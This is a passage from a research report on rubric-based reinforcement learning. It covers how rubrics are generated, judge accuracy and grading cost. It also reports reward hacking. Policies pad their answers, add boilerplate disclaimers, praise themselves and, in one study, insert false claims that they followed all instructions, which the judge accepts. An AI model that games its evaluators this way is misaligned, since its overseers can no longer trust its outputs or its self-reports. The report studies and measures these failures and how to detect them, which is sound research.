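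Only the criterion about the better solvent comes from the reference. The other six come from the question or the model's own knowledge, so no expert has vouched for them. One of these six, which has a weight of 4 (the highest is 5), requires the response to explain how immulcifiers change solubility. A response that pointed out that "immulcifiers" isn't a real word could lose those points.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, produced rubrics for about 110,000 questions with a method they call coarse-to-fine generation:

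1. A model reads the question, a sample response and a set of principles for good rubrics, and writes a candidate rubric. Without a response to look at, models tend to write generic or irrelevant criteria.
2. Several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, write candidates in this way. A model then merges them, removing duplicates and resolving conflicts.
3. A model studies two of the highest-scoring responses and adds criteria for whatever separates an excellent answer from an exceptional one. A check that code is correct might lead to a further check that it handles an edge case efficiently.

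The resulting rubrics are long, averaging more than 30 criteria in medicine and writing, although the recommended maximum under the method's own principles is 25. They are also hard to satisfy, since the open model Qwen3-235B earns only about 60% of the available points. This leaves room for good responses to receive different rewards.

Li and colleagues tested each stage by training Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model, on the medical questions. The model scored 22.8 on HealthBench before training and 60.9 after training with rubrics that GPT-5.1 wrote directly, without any of the three stages. Adding the first stage raised the score to 63.8, the second to 65.0 and the third to 66.2. Together, the three stages added about 5 points, compared with the 38 gained from the directly written rubrics. The third stage helped more on LLMEval-Med, another medical benchmark, where it raised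 the score from 75.6 to 79.5.

Li and colleagues also wrote new rubrics for Gunjal and colleagues' medical questions and trained the same model on each version. It scored 47.7 on HealthBench with the old rubrics and 62.1 with the new ones. But the new rubrics also came from newer models and were probably much longer, and HealthBench rewards answers that cover more points. NAVER's experiment showed how much of such a gain can disappear after adjusting for length, which Li and colleagues did not do.

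A model can also draw on what experts have published. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes ResearchQA, which has 21,400 research questions from 75 fields and takes part of its criteria from survey articles written by specialists. This saves the benchmark's developers work because the specialists have already read and weighed the evidence, but it works only for subjects that have good surveys.

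### Human and synthetic rubrics compared

HealthBench has physicians' rubrics for every conversation, so Gunjal and colleagues could include them in their smaller experiment, with 1,000 HealthBench test prompts. All the rubric rewards used implicit aggregation.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert answers, no rubric | 20.4% |
| Synthetic rubrics without reference answers | 32.0% |
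| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |
| Synthetic rubrics built from reference answers | 35.9% |

The synthetic rubrics built from reference answers did as well as the physicians' rubrics, but the 1.1-point difference is too small to show that they were better. In a separate experiment on the same 1,000 test prompts, rubrics that o3-mini wrote from reference answers gave 37.2%, so results for this kind of synthetic rubric differed between experiments by more than 1.1 points.

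Without reference answers, the result depended on which model wrote the rubrics. In a further test, GPT-4o's rubrics led to a score of 34.2%, close to the 34.8% from physicians' rubrics. Rubrics from five other models, including o3-mini, led to scores between 31.1% and 32.7%. A stronger model can apparently make up for some of the information that reference answers would provide.

The process still needs experts. The best synthetic rubrics relied on reference answers that Gunjal and colleagues used as a stand-in for expert guidance, and the test of whether those rubrics were any good consisted of physicians' criteria. The experiment supports changing the experts' task from writing a rubric to writing a good answer that a model can turn into one.

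It is also unclear whether the result would hold for a stronger policy. A seven-billion-parameter model that earns about a third of the points still has many basics to learn, and either kind of rubric may be enough to teach them. Once the policy gets the basics right, a specialist's less obvious knowledge might matter more. Anticipating serious mistakes might also matter more, and Gunjal and colleagues suspect that their synthetic pitfall criteria failed to do this.

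### Drafts by a model, corrected by experts

Several benchmarks for research agents use rubrics that a model drafted and people checked. Sharma and colleagues object that the draft can influence what reviewers think a good rubric should contain. For example, a reviewer can easily see that a listed dose is wrong, but may not notice that the rubric never mentions a dangerous drug interaction. Sharma and colleagues avoided this risk by having people write all the criteria, but they didn't measure how large it is.

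They did test the reverse arrangement, in which a model edits criteria that people have written. With the original criteria, a judge model's verdicts matched human verdicts with an F1 between 0.72 and 0.76, depending on the agent. After a language model expanded the criteria with extra qualifications and examples, F1 fell to between 0.51 and 0.56. The longer wording probably changed the meaning, so the judge checked something the human writer had not intended.

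Sharma and colleagues conclude that automated expansion cannot replace expert curation. Scale AI has a commercial interest in that conclusion. The experiment shows that having a model expand a finished criterion can damage it, but doesn't test having a model write a rubric from a good reference answer or draft criteria for an expert to correct. A fair test of expert review would give reviewers a fixed number of hours and compare policies trained on the reviewed drafts with policies trained on rubrics that people wrote in the same time.

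### The cost of grading

Once the rubrics exist, a judge has to apply them to every rollout. A run with 64 prompts per step and 8 rollouts per prompt, as in RubricHub, produces 64 × 8 × 300 = 153,600 responses over 300 steps. The number of judge calls depends on whether the judge grades the criteria separately or together. The table assumes ten criteria of 50 tokens each, and 1,500 tokens for the prompt and response combined.

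| | Judge calls | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|
| One call per criterion | 1,536,000 | 2.38 billion |
| All ten criteria in one call | 153,600 | 0.31 billion |

Putting all the criteria in one call cuts the number of calls by a factor of ten but the amount of text by only about eight, because the judge still has to read every criterion. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, reading would cost about $2,400 with separate calls and $310 with combined ones. The judge's output would add to both figures. A person spending one minute on each criterion would need 25,600 hours.

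The number of calls rises quickly with longer rubrics or repeated scoring. Scoring thirty criteria per response, about the RubricHub average in medicine, would take 4.6 million separate calls. Averaging 25 scores for each of the ten criteria, as *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models* does, would take 38.4 million if each score needed its own call. Criteria that a program can check take almost no computation.

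A judge that grades ten criteria in one call can return a separate verdict on each instead of one overall rating, so developers can still see which criteria failed. However, a poor verdict on one criterion may influence the next, and one badly formatted reply can lose all ten. Developers can check for these problems before the training run by grading a few hundred responses both with one combined call and with a separate call for each criterion.

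Grading also takes time, because with separate calls each training step needs 5,120 verdicts before the policy can be updated. Li and colleagues found Qwen3-235B too slow and used gpt-oss-120B, a smaller open model, which gave almost the same HealthBench score after training (66.2 against 66.4). A seven-billion-parameter judge would have needed even less compute, but the policy trained with it scored only 60.3.

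### Testing and repairing criteria

A finished rubric still needs maintenance, and a basic test is to have several graders apply it to the same responses. Under Li and colleagues' principles, scores should be consistent across at least three graders, and across at least three attempts by the same grader. If graders disagree about one criterion much more often than about the others, its wording is probably ambiguous. Short examples can help. In ResearchRubrics, agreement between the judge and people rose by one to three points when the criteria included a few examples of what would count.

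Some criteria are clear but badly designed. PRBench's rules require each criterion to test exactly one thing, but one criterion in its sample rubric on bank liquidity, with a weight of 10, requires a response to state all four steps in a list. A response that states three steps gets zero, just like a response that states none. Splitting the criterion into four, each with a weight of 2.5, would give partial credit.

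Developers also have to check that each weight has the right sign. The pitfall criterion in the bicarbonate rubric describes a mistake (omitting a risk) and has a weight of −1. The one in the boric acid rubric has the same weight but says that the answer must *not* make a certain mistake. Applied literally, it takes a point from every response that avoids the mistake. The fixed positive weights that Gunjal and colleagues used in training avoid this error. Li and colleagues left out pitfall criteria because their judge was unreliable on them. Including them lowered the HealthBench score from 66.2 to 63.2.

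Criteria also need updating when facts change. PRBench's questions span 114 countries and dependencies, and a criterion that states a tax rule or a filing deadline becomes wrong when the law changes. A policy trained on the old criterion would earn reward for outdated advice. Storing a date and a source with each factual criterion makes it easier to find the ones that need checking.

Finally, some criteria stop being useful as the policy improves. A criterion that all eight rollouts for a prompt meet cancels out under GRPO. If four of the ten criteria in the example run were like this from the start, dropping them would save 614,400 separate calls. But a criterion that every response passes may still describe something important, such as telling a patient with chest pain to seek urgent care. Once it is dropped, the policy can omit that advice without losing reward. A safer approach is to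 keep checking the criterion on a sample of responses and restore it if the pass rate falls. Some methods go further and rewrite the rubric during training.

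## How reliably do judges apply a rubric, and what does training do to their errors?

Even a well-written criterion is useful only to the extent that the judge applies it correctly. The judge's mistakes are ordinary measurement error before training, but during training they also change the policy, because GRPO reinforces responses that the judge mistakenly scores highly.

### Agreement before training

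*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) compared possible training judges with three reference judges, stronger models used only for evaluation: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts from RubricHub, and each judge checked the answers criterion by criterion. In the table, a false positive is a criterion that the judge passes and most of the reference judges fail, and a false negative is the reverse. Figures are percentages of all verdicts.

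| Judge | Agreement, medicine | Agreement, science | False positives, medicine | False positives, science | False negatives, medicine | False negatives, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6 | 93.0 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 92.1 | 92.1 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9 | 75.8 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 6.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9 | 67.5 | 37.1 | 31.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

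Qwen3-30B-A3B passed many criteria that responses had not met, but it almost never failed one that they had met. On a similar set of medical prompts, the reference judges gave the untrained policy only about a quarter of the available credit. Qwen3-30B-A3B therefore passed roughly half of the criteria it should have failed.

The reference judges agreed with one another on 95% to 97% of verdicts, but they agreed less with human experts. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges with about 3,200 expert verdicts in each subject, on answers by older GPT-4 models. They measured agreement with macro-F1, the average of the F1 for passes and the F1 for fails. The reference judges scored between 79.4 and 81.3, gpt-oss-120B about 80, and GPT-4o-mini 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. These scores can't be compared exactly with the 95% to 97%, which is simple agreement. But gpt-oss-120B was as close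 to the experts as the reference judges were, so some of its "errors" in the table may be cases in which the reference judges all differ from the experts in the same way.

Human experts also disagree. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) traced 81.8% of the variance in physicians' disagreement to the individual case, and very little to particular physicians or criteria, so better wording alone would not remove the disagreement. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clarifying the rubrics made judges agree more with one another but not with people. *Rubricon* (2026) reports that GPT-5 mini's verdicts agreed on 97.2% of criteria across eight runs, but this does not show that the verdicts were correct, because a judge can misread a criterion the same way every time.

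### Harder material and longer prompts

How reliably judges apply a rubric depends on what they have to read. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 judges on 2,458 pairs of an output and a criterion, each with a human label. Some outputs were research reports, averaging 7,100 tokens, and others were full records of coding agents at work, averaging 49,400 tokens. Judges were scored on balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on met criteria and their accuracy on unmet criteria, so random guessing scores 50%.

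The best judge scored 94.7 on the research reports and 89.4 on the coding records, about the same as the human annotators (94.5 and 90.5). Weaker judges' scores dropped far more on the long coding records, with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B falling from 89.3 to 70.8. These results probably overstate the judges' reliability, because Peng and colleagues had removed about 6% of the original criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify.

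Grading several criteria in one call is cheaper and worked well enough on the reports. On the coding records, every judge tested lost accuracy once a call contained four or five criteria, often by more than ten points. Taking the majority of repeated verdicts from one judge helped, but most of the gain came within the first three to five votes, since voting can't correct a mistake the judge makes every time. The three leading judges shared only 16% of their errors on reports and 21% on coding records, which suggests a panel of different models would catch more errors than repeated votes from one.

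A judge's reliability also depends on the kind of criterion. In *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash graded the same research reports and agreed on 78.5% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.53 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). They disagreed on 27.9% of criteria that asked for critical analysis, but on only 14% to 15% of those that asked for lists or depth. On instruction following, *RubricEval* (2026) found that GPT-4o, a common judge, scored only 55.97% on the benchmark's hard subset.

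### Why false positives matter most

If none of 16 rollouts meets a criterion and the judge wrongly passes each with a probability of 10%, at least one rollout will receive credit in 81% of such groups. If exactly one does, and the rollouts tie on everything else, its advantage is +3.9, so GRPO strongly reinforces a response that failed the criterion.

If a judge's mistakes are random, they reinforce something different each time and largely cancel out. If the judge tends to be fooled by a particular kind of wording, its mistakes all push the policy in the same direction. The policy then produces more of that wording, and the judge makes more mistakes. An error rate measured before training can therefore be much lower than the rate at the end of training.

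False negatives withhold reward from good behaviour, so the policy learns it slowly or not at all. False positives give the policy another, usually easier, way to earn the reward. For example, mentioning a drug interaction takes less knowledge than describing it correctly.

### Comparing scores across tasks

Scores from different rubrics aren't directly comparable. An answer that scores 0.6 on six easy criteria may be worse than one that scores 0.3 on thirty demanding ones. Before training, the reference judges gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct about 0.25 in medicine and 0.30 in science, but this doesn't show that it was better at science than at medicine. Scores also depend on the judge. Rao and Callison-Burch found that Gemini's research agent scored 0.69 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and 0.81 with Gemini 3 Flash. A score is easiest to interpret as a change from a baseline measured with the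 same rubric and judge.

GRPO compares only rollouts for the same prompt, which avoids part of this problem. But its division by the group's standard deviation, as noted earlier, gives close scores as much force as widely spread ones. That matters more when rubrics differ in length and the judge makes mistakes. Here are four rollouts for each of two prompts, with equally weighted criteria:

| | Rubric with 10 criteria | Rubric with 40 criteria |
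|---|---|---|
| Criteria met | 9, 7, 3, 1 | 22, 21, 19, 18 |
| Rewards | 0.90, 0.70, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.550, 0.525, 0.475, 0.450 |
| Standard deviation | 0.316 | 0.040 |
| Advantages | +1.26, +0.63, −0.63, −1.26 | +1.26, +0.63, −0.63, −1.26 |

If the judge gets each verdict wrong with a probability of 10%, independently of the others, the standard deviation of the error in its score is about 0.9 criteria on the short rubric and 1.9 on the long one. On the short rubric, the best and worst rollouts are eight criteria apart, so the judge will nearly always rank them correctly. On the long rubric, the best and worst are only four apart and the top two differ by one, so much of the ranking is noise. The policy update is still equally strong in both cases. Without the division, the top rollout's advantage would be 0.40 on the short rubric and 0.05 on the long one.

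*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that when rewards are binary, dividing by their standard deviation weights each prompt by 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the policy's success rate. The weight is 2 when half the rollouts succeed, about 3 when seven out of eight do, and about 10 when 99% do. *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows that the noise in the update also grows as the variance of the rewards shrinks.

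The obvious remedy is to leave out the division, as the variant Dr. GRPO does. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends it when the easiest prompts seem to dominate the updates. The evidence that it helps varies with the type of reward. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), leaving out the division improved both the quality and the variety of responses when a learned model supplied noisy rewards, but made little difference when the rewards were noise-free. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model on school mathematics with exact answer checks. Two runs with Dr. GRPO reached accuracies of 0.529 and 0.544, against 0.526 for the standard method.

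Rubric rewards are noisy and often close together, so they resemble the case in which the change helped. But raw differences aren't comparable across rubrics either. A strict rubric on which all rollouts score between 0.05 and 0.10 would have almost no influence on training, even if the judge was accurate and the differences were important. Developers could instead grade a sample of rollouts twice and skip the groups whose scores spread no wider than the typical difference between the two gradings.

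### Training with a weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, using 12,519 medical or 19,806 science prompts and 16 rollouts per prompt. For each subject, they did one run with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and one with gpt-oss-120B, keeping everything else the same. Every 25 steps, the policy answered 300 test prompts, and both the training judge and the reference judges graded the answers.

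In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the reward from the training judge kept rising until the end. The reference judges' score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by about step 250, levelled off, and ended at 0.36. To measure how much of the apparent progress was false, the researchers defined an exploitation rate. They took the criteria that the training judge failed at one checkpoint but passed at the next, and calculated the share, by weight, that all three reference judges rejected. If the policy gains credit for 100 equally weighted criteria and all three reference judges reject the same 39, the rate is 39%.

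| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two-thirds of the newly earned credit was false. The rule for identifying false credit is lenient, because a criterion doesn't count as exploited if only two of the three reference judges reject it. For larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the false share again began near 39% and rose by about 25 points, although the reference judges gave these policies higher scores.

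The exploitation rate can rise even if the judge makes no more mistakes than before, because once the policy runs out of real improvements, a constant amount of false credit makes up a larger share of new credit. HealthBench provides a separate check, with physicians' criteria and a different judge, GPT-4.1. With the weak training judge, the policy's HealthBench score rose from 21.4% to a peak of 29.3% at step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. With the strong training judge, it reached 31.9% at step 350 and was still 31.6% at step 450.

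Training with the weak judge therefore improved the policy at first and then made it worse, but the final policy was still better than the base model. This run would not count as reward hacking on HealthBench under the definition in *Correlated Proxies*, which compares only the final policy with the base. Each configuration had only one training run, so the peak could come at a different point in a repeat.

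### Three kinds of judge error

The four runs produced 53,447 cases in which the training judge gave new credit that all three reference judges rejected. GPT-5.4 described the error in each case, and Mahmoud and colleagues grouped the descriptions into three categories. The examples below apply these categories to the bicarbonate rubric.

| Error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Passing a criterion with several parts when only some are present | 36.0% | The criterion asks for 150 mEq over four hours. The response gives the dose but no period. |
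| Treating something implied as if the response had stated it | 34.6% | The criterion asks why treatment begins with a partial correction. The response recommends one but gives no reason. |
| Matching the topic instead of the exact claim | 29.4% | The criterion asks for the risk of correcting the acidosis too fast. The response says only that treatment carries risks. |

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as gpt-oss-120B, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both judges, in both subjects and throughout training. The policy produced more of the kinds of answer that the judge had wrongly credited from the start, rather than new kinds.

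The grading prompt already told the judge to fail a criterion if any part was missing, so a clear instruction was not enough. Splitting criteria with several parts into separate items, as PRBench's rules require, should prevent many errors of the first kind. It would prevent fewer errors of the other two kinds, which can occur even when a criterion tests a single claim.

### Deciding when to stop

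If quality peaks at step 200, the checkpoint saved there is the best policy, but the training reward doesn't identify it. Grading every checkpoint with three leading models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which needs no outside judge.

The method gives the policy a test prompt together with its rubric and samples ten responses. The policy then calculates how probable those responses are with the rubric in view and without it:

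gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

Suppose the average log-probability per token is −1.1 without the rubric and −0.8 with it. The gap is −0.3, so removing the rubric makes each token about 26% less probable on average. If training goes well, the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would have written with it, and the gap moves towards zero. If the gap stops closing or widens again, the policy has probably stopped learning to meet the rubric.

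This works because the policy writes good responses when it can see the criteria. In medicine, the reference judges gave the untrained model 0.75 when it could see the rubric and 0.25 when it could not. The score with the rubric stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout the weak-judge run, so the target changed little.

Within each of the four runs, the gap correlated with the reference judges' score at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The training reward always peaked at or near the end. In the medical runs with the weak judge, the checkpoint with the best gap had a reference score at most 0.13% below the peak, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% below for the checkpoint with the highest training reward. The difference is small because quality fell slowly after its peak, and stopping at the right time would matter more in a run where quality fell faster.

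A developer can recognise the peak only after training past it, so the method requires saved checkpoints. The developer also can't tell from the gap which criteria the policy is exploiting or whether the rubric itself is sound.

### Planting a known bias

In an ordinary training run, several biases act at once, and nobody knows exactly when the policy began to exploit them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built the CHERRL environment to separate these biases. One judge scores the response against the rubric. A second checks only for a planted feature and adds 0.5 to the reward if it finds that feature. The policy trains on the combined reward, while the researchers track the rubric score separately.

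The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on VerInstruct, an instruction-following dataset, and on HealthBench. Each run had one planted bias, which favored certain words, a certain format, phrases of blessing, or self-praise. Six of the eight runs led to reward hacking. They dated its onset to the step when the bonus had clearly separated the two scores and the favored feature had become common among high-scoring responses.

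| Dataset | Planted bias | Onset (step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessings | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 91 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio covers the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A value above 1 means the feature was more common in good responses than in poor ones. In both datasets, the policy found a bias sooner when the feature was already more common in good responses. A likely explanation is that training reinforced the feature along with the good work until it was frequent enough for the bonus to drive further increases. There were only six runs, but the order was the same in both datasets and when the researchers changed the size of the bonus.

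Self-praise took more than 450 steps to appear and then did the most damage, so a few hundred steps without visible problems do not prove that a judge is safe. The policy trained with this bias scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 42.8 for the base model and 47.4 after training without a planted bias. Because the final policy was worse than the base model, the run meets even the narrower definition of reward hacking.

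Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searches the training logs, with their prompts, responses and total scores, for the onset of a shortcut. It compares early and late responses, forms a hypothesis about the shortcut, and narrows down the step at which the shortcut spread. Its best version found all six onsets, with an average error of 20 steps. Monitors that examined each step in isolation missed three. A planted bias with a fixed bonus is simpler than the overlapping biases of a real judge, so the agent may do worse on ordinary logs.

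### Stronger judges and cheaper ones

Replacing GPT-4o-mini with gpt-oss-120B as the judge was the most effective remedy in the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, but 15% to 28% of new credit was still false, and the stronger judge cost substantially more to run. Even accurate verdicts cannot make up for what the rubric leaves out.

A small model's internal state can yield better judgments than its written verdicts. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state after it has processed the prompt, the response and one criterion, and estimates the probability that the response meets the criterion. They measured a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's agreement with GPT-4o's verdicts on science questions. Macro-F1 was 0.44 when the model wrote its verdicts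 and 0.84 with the probe.

Xie and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B-Base with different judges. The policy's rubric score, graded by GPT-4o, rose from 0.232 to 0.643 with the 1.7-billion-parameter probe as judge, and to 0.594 with an eight-billion-parameter model that wrote out its verdicts. Grading took 25 hours with the larger judge and 2.3 hours with the probe. Using the probe shortened the whole run by only about a fifth, because grading runs in parallel and the policy still has to write its responses. The GPT-4o labels used to train the probe cost about $2.43.

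Probes on larger models agreed with GPT-4o slightly more often but produced worse policies. The policy trained with the four-billion-parameter probe scored 0.588, compared with 0.506 for the eight-billion-parameter one. Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger probes gave nearly all rollouts very high or very low scores, so the scores within a GRPO group varied little. Agreement on a fixed set of responses is therefore not enough to choose a training judge.

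These results also depend heavily on GPT-4o, which supplied the probe's training labels and graded the final policies. In a blind comparison, members of the research team preferred the trained policy to the base model on 72 of 100 questions, so the improvement did not appear only in GPT-4o's grades. But the comparison doesn't show that the probe is harder to exploit than the larger judge. The probe's macro-F1 fell to 0.74 on responses from two other models, and training also moves a policy's responses away from those the probe was trained on.

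### Judges trained on human verdicts

He, Li and colleagues (2025), mostly at Meta, trained Llama 4 Maverick as a judge on experts' verdicts for their paper *AdvancedIF*. The model first learned to imitate human gradings and their justifications on about 5,000 prompts. It was then trained by reinforcement learning on about 14,000 more, with a reward for each verdict that matched the expert's. Its F1 against human verdicts rose from 0.515 to 0.656 after the first stage and 0.728 after the second, about the same as o3-mini's 0.723.

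With the untrained judge, the policy, also Llama 4 Maverick, learned to add sentences claiming that it had followed all the instructions, and the judge accepted these claims. He et al. found the trained judge harder to fool but still not reliable enough, so they added two criteria to every rubric, one against verbose self-evaluation and other odd artefacts and one against responses that stop before the end. When they removed these criteria, the exploits returned. They give only examples as evidence, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the judge and how much from the criteria.

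The complete method raised the share of AdvancedIF prompts on which the policy met every criterion from 51.4% to 58.1%. On MultiChallenge, a separate benchmark of long conversations, the score rose from 37.4 to 40.3. An F1 of 0.728 still means that many verdicts are wrong, and the two extra criteria cover only exploits the researchers had already noticed.

### Rubric Dropout

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the same judge but changes which criteria count. At each training step, the method excludes a random 30% or 50% of a prompt's criteria from the score. All rollouts for the prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores remain comparable. A stock phrase that satisfies "is well organised" then earns credit only when that criterion counts, while a response that is better in many ways earns credit nearly every time. The judge still grades every criterion,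 so the method adds no judge calls.

The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, again with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, served as the reference judge on two benchmarks that the policies had not trained on. These are the results for the largest model:

| Benchmark | Criteria dropped | Best score | Average score, steps 400–600 | Criteria wrongly passed |
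|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.4% |
| | 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 38.9% |
| | 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 37.2% |
| ResearchQA | None | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.3% |
| | 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 | 29.8% |
| | 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5% |

Dropout barely changed the best score, but it made the later decline smaller. On ResearchQA, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. Smaller models gained less consistently, and dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none. Each condition was run only once, so the differences of one or two points on HealthBench Hard could be due to chance.

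Some rubrics state the same requirement more than once. If three criteria repeat it and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, the requirement disappears only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which improved the reference judge's scores further at every model size. The opposite approach, giving more weight to the criteria that differ most between rollouts, lowered the late HealthBench Hard average to 27.0. Those may be the criteria the policy is starting to exploit.

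Stopping at the right time helped more than dropout. The ResearchQA policy trained without dropout peaked at 67.5, about ten points above the best dropout run's average late in training. Dropout is more useful when a developer has no reliable way to find the peak, because it reduces how much the score drops when training continues past it.

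## Why can the rubric score rise while the answers get worse?

A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still give a poor answer a high reward. The rubric may have no criterion for what is wrong with the answer, in which case it needs more criteria. The rubric may also have the right criterion, but because the reward adds all the criteria together, the answer can make up for failing it by meeting several easier ones. Fixing this requires a different way of combining the existing criteria.

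### Better with the rubric, worse without it

Mahmoud and colleagues studied the medical run that used gpt-oss-120B, the stronger of their two training judges. Their three reference judges compared the final policy's answers with the base model's. They preferred the final policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the rubric, but preferred the base model's on 78.4% when they were not.

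In the comparison without a rubric, the judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Base model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and completeness was the only quality that improved. The judges had instructions to rate a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, accurate answer. This standard is sensible for medical advice, but it favours the base model's style and may have widened the gap.

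A better training judge made the drop in the overall rating smaller but did not prevent it. In the medical runs, the rating fell by 2.26 with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and by 0.95 with the stronger gpt-oss-120B. In the science runs, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31, respectively.

### What the criteria reward

Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 rubric criteria from 500 prompts by what they rewarded or penalised. Presence-based criteria, which reward an answer for including something, accounted for 90.2% of the weight. Absence-based criteria, which penalise errors or unwanted content, accounted for 8.6%. Nearly half of all the weight went to criteria that require one specific statement, for example that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass during pregnancy. A rubric writer can list the facts a good answer should contain, but can't list every false or irrelevant thing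 an answer might add.

Training raised the share of presence-based criteria the policy met from 27.6% to 42.5%, but the share of absence-based criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was on criteria for safety disclaimers, which a policy can meet by appending a stock sentence.

The researchers also tracked the answers to each prompt across checkpoints. When the policy met more presence-based criteria, its answers tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more incorrect claims (0.20). The correlation with the share of claims that were incorrect was about zero, which suggests that the longer answers contained more errors mainly because they made more claims. Meeting absence-based criteria had no such link with length.

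This evidence is correlational, since Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a policy on more balanced rubrics. When they repeated the analysis on HealthBench, where physicians' rubrics give absence-based criteria 22.5% of the weight, the overall rating fell less, by 0.24. That doesn't show that better balance helps, because the same policy, trained on the same lopsided criteria, wrote both sets of answers.

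### Adding what was missing

*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether omission was the whole problem by adding the missing criteria. It used the same base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same medical prompts and the same instructions for judging without a rubric. GPT-5.4 compared each trained policy with the base model, which had a rubric score of 22.6 and wrote 2,432 characters on average.

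| Training reward | Preferred to base model | Rubric score | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 3.1% | 35.7 | 9,195 |
| Sum with two general criteria added | 4.3% | 37.6 | 8,457 |
| Sum with more weight on absence-based criteria | 8.5% | 36.4 | 9,106 |
| Overall preference over the base model's answer | 65.4% | 27.5 | 3,584 |
| FORK | 68.0% | 32.5 | 3,533 |

The two general criteria required every part of the answer to be necessary and every claim to be correct. The original rubrics mostly ignored both requirements, yet adding the criteria to the sum changed almost nothing. One likely reason is that two criteria have little weight among twenty or thirty. Another is that nearly every long answer fails a criterion that applies to every sentence, and a criterion that all rollouts fail has no effect under GRPO.

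FORK, the method that Ryu and colleagues propose, measures the same two qualities sentence by sentence. Its precision score is the share of sentences that are both correct and necessary. A sentence counts as necessary if it contributes enough towards meeting the rubric, and sentences that serve the same criterion split the credit, so repetition earns less. The reward is the harmonic mean of precision P and the rubric score R:

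reward = 2PR / (P + R)

A padded answer with coverage R = 0.8 and precision P = 0.2 would get 0.50 from an ordinary average but only 0.32 from the harmonic mean. An answer with 0.5 on both would get 0.50 either way. Training with the ordinary average led to a rubric score of 26.2, compared with 32.5 for the harmonic mean, because the average let high precision make up for low coverage.

Information about errors and padding was therefore useful, but its effect depended on how the reward used it. The success of the policy trained on overall preference is weaker evidence, because its reward was nearly the same as the test.

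In an extreme case of padding, the weighted-sum policy answered a question about whether allergies cause coughing, signed off with "Stay well!", and then restarted its answer under a new heading several times.

### How cheap criteria offset a critical one

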